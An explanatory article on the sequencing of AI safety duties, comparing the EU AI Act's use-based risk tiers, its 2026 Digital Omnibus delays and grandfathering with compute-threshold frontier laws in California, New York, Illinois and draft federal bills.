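# Sequencing AI safety obligations by risk tier versus by capability

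## How a safety rule comes to apply, and what can switch it on

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), sequencing is the order in which legal duties take effect for the companies that build, sell and use AI systems. Legislators rarely start every duty on the same day. The European Union's AI Act, for example, became law in 2024 but will not apply in full until August 2028. Some duties depend on a system's purpose, such as choosing whom to hire. Others depend on how much computing went into training the system's underlying model, or on what that model can do. A duty's trigger is the fact that brings a system or company under that duty.

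Developers keep releasing models while a staged law takes effect, so the most dangerous systems could arrive before the duties meant for them. Whether they do depends partly on the law's timetable, and partly on which trigger the legislators chose and what counts as "dangerous".

### Four dates

Journalists often write that a law has "taken effect", which can refer to any of several dates. The legislature approves the final text on the adoption date. The text becomes part of the law on the date of entry into force. Companies must meet the duties in it from the application date, and an authority can investigate or punish a breach from the enforcement date. Adoption and enforcement can be years apart.

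The AI Act bears the date 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its later dates differ from one part to the next, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows:

| Duties in the AI Act | Application date | Enforcement date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
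| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. "High-risk" is one of the Act's risk tiers, each of which groups uses that carry the same duties. The high-risk rows show a single date because enforcement of the Act as a whole began in August 2026, so authorities can enforce any later duty from the day it takes effect.

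The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a drafting manual for EU laws, gives two reasons for separating the dates. A law may create new bodies that have to be set up before they can act, and the people who must obey the law may need time to prepare.

Neither reason fully explains the year between application and enforcement for general-purpose models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that developers owed these duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed a voluntary code that gives companies a way to demonstrate compliance, but Meta did not sign it.

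Lawmakers can also change the date a rule takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk uses were due to apply. It postponed those duties by sixteen months, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

### Products that already exist

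Grandfathering exempts products already on sale from a new rule, or gives them extra time to comply. The AI Act does both.

The EU AI Act gives providers of older general-purpose models extra time to comply. According to *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, a model new to the market after 2 August 2025 must comply immediately, while the provider of an older one has until 2 August 2027.

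High-risk systems get something closer to a standing exemption. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the application date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

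Grandfathering spares companies from rebuilding products that were lawful when they designed them, and it can make a law easier to pass. Its drawback is the incentives it creates. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of the practice in environmental policy, found that it removes the reason to clean up ahead of a rule, since existing users get preferential treatment over newcomers. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, concluded from American air-pollution law that exemptions without significant limits create undesirable incentives and that fairness does not justify them. It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Developers replace their leading models much faster than utilities replace power stations, so an exempt model may soon drop out of use anyway, but an exempt hiring tool that works well enough could stay on sale for years.

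### Measuring the delay

Let *A* be the day a system arrives, and *E* the first day on which an authority can enforce, against that system, the duty meant for it. The enforcement lag is then

*L* = *E* − *A*.

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March 2027 and a regulator can first enforce the matching duty on 1 September 2028. The lag is 18 months. If the company had instead released the model on 1 March 2029, the lag would be minus 6 months, because the regulator could have enforced the duty from six months before the release. Ideally, a safety law would have a negative lag, but this doesn't show whether anybody actually enforced the rule.

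*E* depends on the system as well as the law, because of grandfathering. Under the EU's actual dates, a hypothetical developer that released a general-purpose model on 2 July 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, a lag of 25 months. A competitor that released one on 2 September 2025 had to comply at once, and the Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, a lag of 11 months. The older model therefore gets 14 more months of lag because it was released two months earlier. Where an exemption has no end date, *E* may never come, and the lag has no upper limit.

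There is also some choice about *A*, since a model might "arrive" when training ends, when the developer's own staff start using it, or when the public can. The examples above count from public release, which gives the smallest lag. The lag doesn't measure harm, because a company may comply long before anyone can force it to, and the product may be harmless anyway.

### One model, three triggers

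A developer releases a hypothetical general chatbot called Heron in the EU on 2 October 2025. On 2 March 2026, a recruitment firm starts selling a product built on Heron that ranks job applicants. In October 2026, outside testers discover that Heron can help an attacker break into company networks when it has better software tools and more time to work on each problem. Three kinds of trigger could bring Heron under a duty, each at a different time.

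Training compute is the earliest trigger. It is the number of arithmetic operations that the developer's computers perform while training a model, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) The AI Act's compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Running continuously at 10^15 operations per second, one chip would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

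If training Heron took 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, it is above the threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Heron's developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer could have predicted all this before training began. The rules therefore apply to Heron on the day of its release, a year before anyone learns about its skill at break-ins. The enforcement lag is ten months.

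The position of the threshold matters a good deal, however. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts the EU's figure with the 10^26 that US Executive Order 14110 used for its reporting duties. Heron is below that figure by a factor of more than three, so such a rule would impose no duties on it, whatever its capabilities.

A trigger based on use, by contrast, depends on the product's intended purpose, which the seller states in its instructions and sales material. Heron itself never enters the EU's high-risk tier, but the applicant-ranking product does, because employment is a listed use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the EU has just postponed the duties for these uses. The main duties fall on the recruitment firm that sells the product under its own name, and they apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest,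 21 months after the product went on sale. Because the product was on the market before that date, the duties may never apply to it if the firm leaves the design unchanged and sells only to private employers.

The discovery of October 2026 would set off a capability trigger, which depends on what a model proves able to do. Companies have written most rules of this kind so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger security and deployment controls. If Heron's developer had such a framework with a threshold for cyberattacks, its promise would take effect once the tests showed that Heron had crossed that threshold. This would involve no statutory date and, in most cases, no outside authority.

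Under the AI Act, the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. This adds little for Heron, which is already presumed to pose systemic risk because it exceeds the compute threshold. If Heron were trained with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that presumption would not apply, and the systemic-risk duties might not apply until somebody found the dangerous ability and officials acted on it.

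Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see this trade-off as a reason to use both training compute and capability. They consider compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but a sensible first filter, because a developer can measure and forecast it early. They think capability, which is more closely tied to harm, should decide when a company has to add safeguards. Ideally, they would set limits on risk itself, expressed as the probability of a given amount of damage, but they concede that nobody can yet estimate those numbers reliably. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also advises against using training compute alone.

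Existing compute thresholds count the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it afterwards (inference), a gap that *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies and Heron also illustrates. Heron's developer did not train it further between October 2025 and October 2026. The new ability came from better tools and longer running time, neither of which changed the FLOP count that determines its legal status.

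Legislators sometimes base a rule on the company instead of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists revenue and spending, along with compute, as the more common thresholds in regulation. Company-based thresholds are easy to check, but they can miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, the California report's example. They can also cover a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

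### What "most dangerous" means

The 2024 text of the law reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. This definition covers two very different kinds of danger. For example, a model that carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a cyberattack costing €50 billion would have an expected loss of €50 million a year. So would a hiring tool that wrongly turns away 10,000 people a year, at an average cost to each of €5,000. Few people would regard the two as the same problem. The cyberattack will probably never happen, but if it does, the damage may be impossible to repair. The hiring tool harms people every week, most of whom never learn of it.

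On one reading, the most dangerous systems are the very capable models that might cause a rare catastrophe. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks from the most advanced models that are mostly of this kind, such as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. On the other reading, the most dangerous systems are the ordinary ones that make consequential decisions about a great many people. The high-risk tier leans toward this reading, since the European Union names bias, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency among the problems its requirements address. The division is not clean, because the Commission's list for advanced models also includes threats to fundamental rights, and the high-risk tier also covers safety components whose failure could kill someone.

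Still, the choice of reading can reverse someone's judgment of a sequence. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025) describes the Act as regulating AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, and the capability-based duties came first. Someone worried about catastrophe can find this order about right, since duties for the most powerful models apply 28 months before those for hiring tools. Someone worried about everyday harm will find it backwards, apart from the early bans on practices such as social scoring. They would add, correctly, that both sets of duties would have been enforceable from 2 August 2026 under the original schedule, and that the EU chose to delay the hiring rules. For Heron, the first observer counts a lag of ten months, while the second counts at least 21 months on a product that may turn out to be exempt.

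## Rules ordered by use: the EU's high-risk tiers

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by the purpose their sellers intend, so the applicant-ranking product can enter its high-risk tier but Heron cannot. The Act has four tiers: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. The tiers can overlap, since a high-risk system that interacts with people must also meet the transparency duties.

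### From banned to unregulated

The amended Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but they may use it to look for a missing person or to prevent an imminent attack, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

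The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU safety law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. Annex I to the Act lists the relevant safety laws, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Software that steers a surgical robot would enter the tier by this route.

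The other route is a list of uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* groups into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entries can be narrow. The list includes credit scoring but not financial fraud detection, and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

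A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability, is always high-risk. The company that sells the system decides for itself whether the system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasoning and register the system before sale, but it doesn't need an authority's approval.

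The transparency duties are lighter and are meant to let people know when they are dealing with AI or looking at something it made. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* distinguishes two of them: companies that supply generative systems must put a technical mark on the output, and organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. The labelling duty also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human editor had control of it.

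Most AI products, such as spam filters and video games, fall into the last tier and carry almost no duties under the Act. But everyone who supplies AI or uses it professionally must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Until July 2026, they had a stricter duty to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy".

### Classifying one hiring tool

Suppose the recruitment firm's product reads CVs, compares them with a job description and shows recruiters its top five candidates. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* contains a checklist for such cases, which starts with the system's intended purpose.

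The firm checks the bans first. If the product also judged applicants' moods from video interviews, the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace would probably apply and the firm could not sell it. The product only reads CVs, so that ban does not apply. No product-safety law covers recruitment software, so the product route does not apply either. The list of uses covers it, because point 4(a) includes AI that analyses and filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

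The remaining question is whether the tool qualifies for the exemption for systems without significant risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples from its draft guidelines, describes almost exactly this tool and classifies it as high-risk, even though recruiters can override its rankings. *Employment Spotlight*, a commentary from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that employers cannot change this result just by putting a human in the loop. The Commission treats an interview scheduler and a tool that files CVs in a searchable database as exempt. Software that helps candidates improve their own CVs falls outside the category. A system that decides who sees a targeted job advertisement is high-risk because people who never hear about a job cannot apply for it.

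The European Commission was supposed to publish this advice by 2 February 2026, but the firm would have had to wait until May for a draft. The draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, was open for comment until 23 July, ten days before the duties were originally due to start.

Once the duties apply, the Act divides them between the provider, here the recruitment firm, and the deployer, the employer that uses the product. The provider has more of them. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* lists a continuous process for finding and reducing risks, relevant and representative data, technical documentation and automatic logs. activeMind.legal's *Article 16* adds that the firm must run a quality management system, check that the product conforms to the Act, sign a declaration, attach the CE marking that goes on regulated goods in Europe, and register the product.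 The firm can do the conformity check itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

The employer's duties have more to do with the people affected. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed is dangerous, it must stop and alert the provider and the authorities. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority and get an explanation of the decision. For most breaches by either company, Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% for a banned practice.

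A national authority would supervise this product because the recruitment firm and Heron's developer are separate companies. If Heron's developer sold its own hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise it.

### Why the high-risk duties come last

The bans came first, in February 2025. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months ahead of the first high-risk duties, so the tiers do not take effect in descending order of risk.

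The preparation needed to comply explains the order better than the danger does. A company can obey a ban by not selling the product, but to obey a rule that a hiring tool must be appropriately accurate, it has to know how to measure accuracy and how much is enough, and the Act doesn't give a number.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill that gap. These are technical specifications that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. It may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. The Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards and later moved it to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates.

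Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Hanane Taidi, who heads a trade association for testing and certification companies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that "the system cannot fully function" until these authorities exist, because without them nobody can officially approve the independent bodies that assess products.

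### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission responded in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. According to Annexa's *EU AI Act timeline 2026*, the duties for listed uses would have started six months after confirmation that the standards were ready, and those for regulated products twelve months after. Even if the standards never came, the duties would have started by 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

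The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, kept the two backstop dates but dropped the link to standards. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the standards were ready, its own proposal would have required the hiring firm to comply from 1 August 2027. The final law gives the firm four more months. The fixed date can never be earlier than the date under the proposal would have been. In return, companies know in advance when they must comply, because the date no longer depends on the Commission confirming that the standards are ready.

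The talks nearly ran out of time. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about the list of product-safety laws. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* dates the deal to 6 May. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the law, partly because several later steps could count as adoption. According to the European Union's Official Journal, Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council approved the law on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

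| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, apart from the next row |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
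| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also left alone the dates for general-purpose models and the start of enforcement in August 2026.

The EU can move fast when a rule needs no standards. The new bans began to apply less than five months after the signing. They cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as "nudification" apps do, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the bans if its product is meant to produce such material, or if users can predictably and repeatedly get the product to do so and the supplier has not taken reasonable precautions.

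Other changes made the high-risk tier smaller. An AI feature that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would therefore usually fall outside the tier. Machinery moved from the Act's main high-risk regime to the machinery safety law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. To ease the shortage of assessors, the Omnibus also lets bodies approved under other product-safety laws assess high-risk AI if they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

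In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that these changes mostly bought time. Raposo welcomes the ban on intimate images as a real fix for a specific problem, but thinks the Act's main faults are in its design. A single set of standards has to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless for another. Qualified assessors are also scarce. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard did not exist may still be waiting for it when the new date arrives.

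In *The AI Omnibus*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that important safeguards are being weakened before they take effect, whereas Raposo considers the Act too demanding. The group thinks the Commission should have finished the standards on time and put resources into enforcement instead of reopening the law.

The usual reply is that companies cannot meet duties whose technical content nobody has written yet. The preamble to the Omnibus makes the milder claim that starting on time without standards, guidance or national authorities would have raised costs by more than the original date was worth. This seems right about the cost, but the claim that compliance was impossible goes too far. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the standards are voluntary, and that the law depends instead on authorities in the member states. The hiring firm assesses its own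 product, so it could have complied in August 2026 without a standard or an outside assessor, though it would have spent more on lawyers and run some risk that an authority would later reject its methods. The reply is more convincing for regulated products that need an outside body's approval.

Raposo's criticism is strongest on what happens next. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have the standards and other support ready in time, but the new dates apply even if it doesn't. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027 as in 2026.

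### Tools that were there first

The postponement also enlarged the exemption for older products. Article 111 originally exempted high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026, according to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The cut-off is now the day the high-risk duties begin, so it moved with them. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 would have had to comply immediately under the old dates, but is now exempt until its design changes significantly. Since a single early sale also exempts later units of the same design, a firm that plans to launch in early 2028 has a good reason to sell one copy before December 2027.

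Article 111 exempts "operators", which includes both the employer and the firm that sold the tool. An applicant rejected by an exempt tool in 2029 may therefore have no right under the AI Act to learn that AI was involved, although data protection law might still help. The exemption does not cover banned practices.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change, and the Omnibus offers no test. The recruitment firm will probably want to replace Heron with a newer model within a year or two. If that ends the exemption, few AI products will keep it for long, but otherwise a tool could change almost completely and remain exempt. The uncertainty also gives the firm a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make the rankings fairer, because a big enough improvement would subject it to all the duties.

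### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado tried a similar approach with Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The law covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to assess the system's impact, tell people about its use, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal.

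This overlaps a good deal with the EU's list, and both laws would have covered the applicant-ranking product. Colorado's law treated older tools differently. Its obligations applied to deployers from a set date, regardless of when they had bought the system, so selling or installing one early gave no advantage.

The 2024 law was due to apply from 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before it had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The replacement drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It keeps notice to the people affected, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review.

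The two most prominent laws that regulate AI by use have both been delayed shortly before their main duties were due, and in Colorado the delay ended in a much weaker law. Two cases don't prove much, but laws of this type may be easy to postpone because they impose duties on many ordinary employers, banks and insurers, who have little spare capacity for compliance and plenty of local influence.

### Is use the right trigger?

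The best argument for use tiers is that much of the harm from AI depends on context. The same model can suggest a recipe or reject a job applicant, and only the second task needs legal safeguards. Rules for a particular use can also be specific. An employer can tell applicants that AI ranked them, and the recruitment firm can test whether its rankings put women or older people at a disadvantage. Heron's developer could do neither very well, since it doesn't know who will apply for which job.

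Rules ordered by use are hard to apply to general models because these models have many uses. Suppose an employer skips the recruitment firm's product, pastes 200 CVs into Heron and asks for the best five. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who gives a general system a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. A small employer is unlikely to know this, and even less likely to be able to write technical documentation for a model someone else trained. The Act requires the original provider to help, and the Omnibus added fines for not helping. But Heron's developer can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

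A list of uses can also fall behind events. Nudification apps were already widespread when the EU banned them. The ban covers both apps intended for this purpose and general image generators whose capabilities make such pictures a foreseeable result. The drafters evidently concluded that the rule could not rely only on how a seller describes its product.

Annex III does not cover some dangers. It includes AI used as a safety component in a power grid, but not AI that could help an attacker shut the grid down, and an attacker is unlikely to register as a deployer. Heron's ability to break into networks therefore does not affect its use tier. The AI Act addresses that kind of danger through separate duties for general-purpose models.

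## Rules switched on by training compute

A rule based on training compute applies to a model according to how many operations its training took, so it can cover a chatbot like Heron whether customers use it to write recipes or to attack a power grid.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four. For models that use only part of their network for each token, *N* includes only the parameters in use.

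Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, about the size of a model that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A larger Meta model from the same year had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The larger one used almost four times that, but well under the 10^26 FLOP threshold that American legislators use. Heron, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, also falls between the two thresholds.

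Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can also check the figure using the number of chips and the length of the training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full capacity for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or a little over five weeks on 100,000 chips. Real training runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so an outsider also has to guess how busy they were.

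There is no standard method for measuring training compute, but Heim and Koessler think the details matter little for a legal threshold because the compute used for leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that undercounts by 20% delays reaching the threshold by roughly two months. This is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but less so about a particular model that ends up just under the threshold.

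At fourfold annual growth, training compute takes about twenty months to rise from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A legislature that picks the American threshold of 10^26 over the European one of 10^25 in effect postpones the duty by that long for the leading developers.

### Training that comes later

The formula covers pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Whether this later training counts towards the threshold is a legal choice.

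Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning compute out of the count. They argue that the research linking compute to performance covers only pre-training, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep updating the count. They also note that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14%.

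Legislators have mostly chosen to count compute beyond the original training run. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests adding up the compute used for everything meant to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic training data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. California uses nearly the same wording.

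The legislators' choice has held up better. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations for each stage, the model would be above the American threshold under the Illinois wording but well below it by Heim and Koessler's method.

Counting all training compute creates a different problem when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a company publishes a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations, and a startup downloads it and spends another 1.5 × 10^25 on improvements. The total is 1.05 × 10^26. On its face, the Illinois wording could make the startup a frontier developer, though it did only a seventh of the total training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address this by treating a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes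 use more than a third of the original compute. The startup's changes used a sixth, so it would not qualify.

### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in the United States. Companies training or planning to train a model above it had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights (the parameter values, which a thief could use to run a copy), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required companies to report very large computing clusters, regardless of their use.

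No known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that a model xAI released the following month exceeded the threshold.

California's legislature had meanwhile adopted the figure for a much more demanding bill. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the main objections were that the bill created new liability for harms, required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models, and required cloud companies to verify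 their customers' identities.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, partly over its compute trigger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks. A year later, he signed a law that used the same compute threshold but required far less of the companies above it.

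### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines two levels of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

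Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases (National Law Review). A large developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover topics such as outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights, incident response, and risks from the company's own use of its models (Mayer Brown, 2025).

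Under California's law, developers make their own safety promises rather than meeting a safety level set by the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking one of those promises. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about risks for later policy, and says California still has to decide how to carry it out, including which companies to cover.

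Existing models are partly exempt. The transparency report is due on release, so a model released in December 2025 needed no report unless the developer later changed it substantially. But a large developer's framework must cover all its frontier models, including existing ones.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version included a test based on how much a company had spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law closely follows California's, including the $500 million revenue test. It applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

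Illinois was third. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and that it is the first state law to require outside safety audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also have a published framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply.

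The statute sets no later date for the other duties, so they begin in January 2027. They include transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection, a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and regular reports to the state summarizing any risk assessments of internal use. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in Illinois.

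Illinois phases in its requirements in a slightly odd order. From 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments made under its framework, but the state doesn't require a framework until 2028. The gap may not matter in practice, since any company affected probably already has a framework for California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their leading models in all three states.

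| Law | Applies from | Who owes the fullest duties | Ordinary deadline for incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 | The same | 72 hours | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |

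All three laws target rare catastrophes. Illinois, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. Bias in a hiring tool would not qualify, however many applicants it led the tool to reject.

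### The federal drafts

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft that is not formally before Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's requirements for frontier models, including transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The draft would also have restricted state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

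The frontier part became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on it after its referral to committee that day. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the line of 10^26 and counts later training, as Illinois does, but it has three levels instead of two:

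| Level | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

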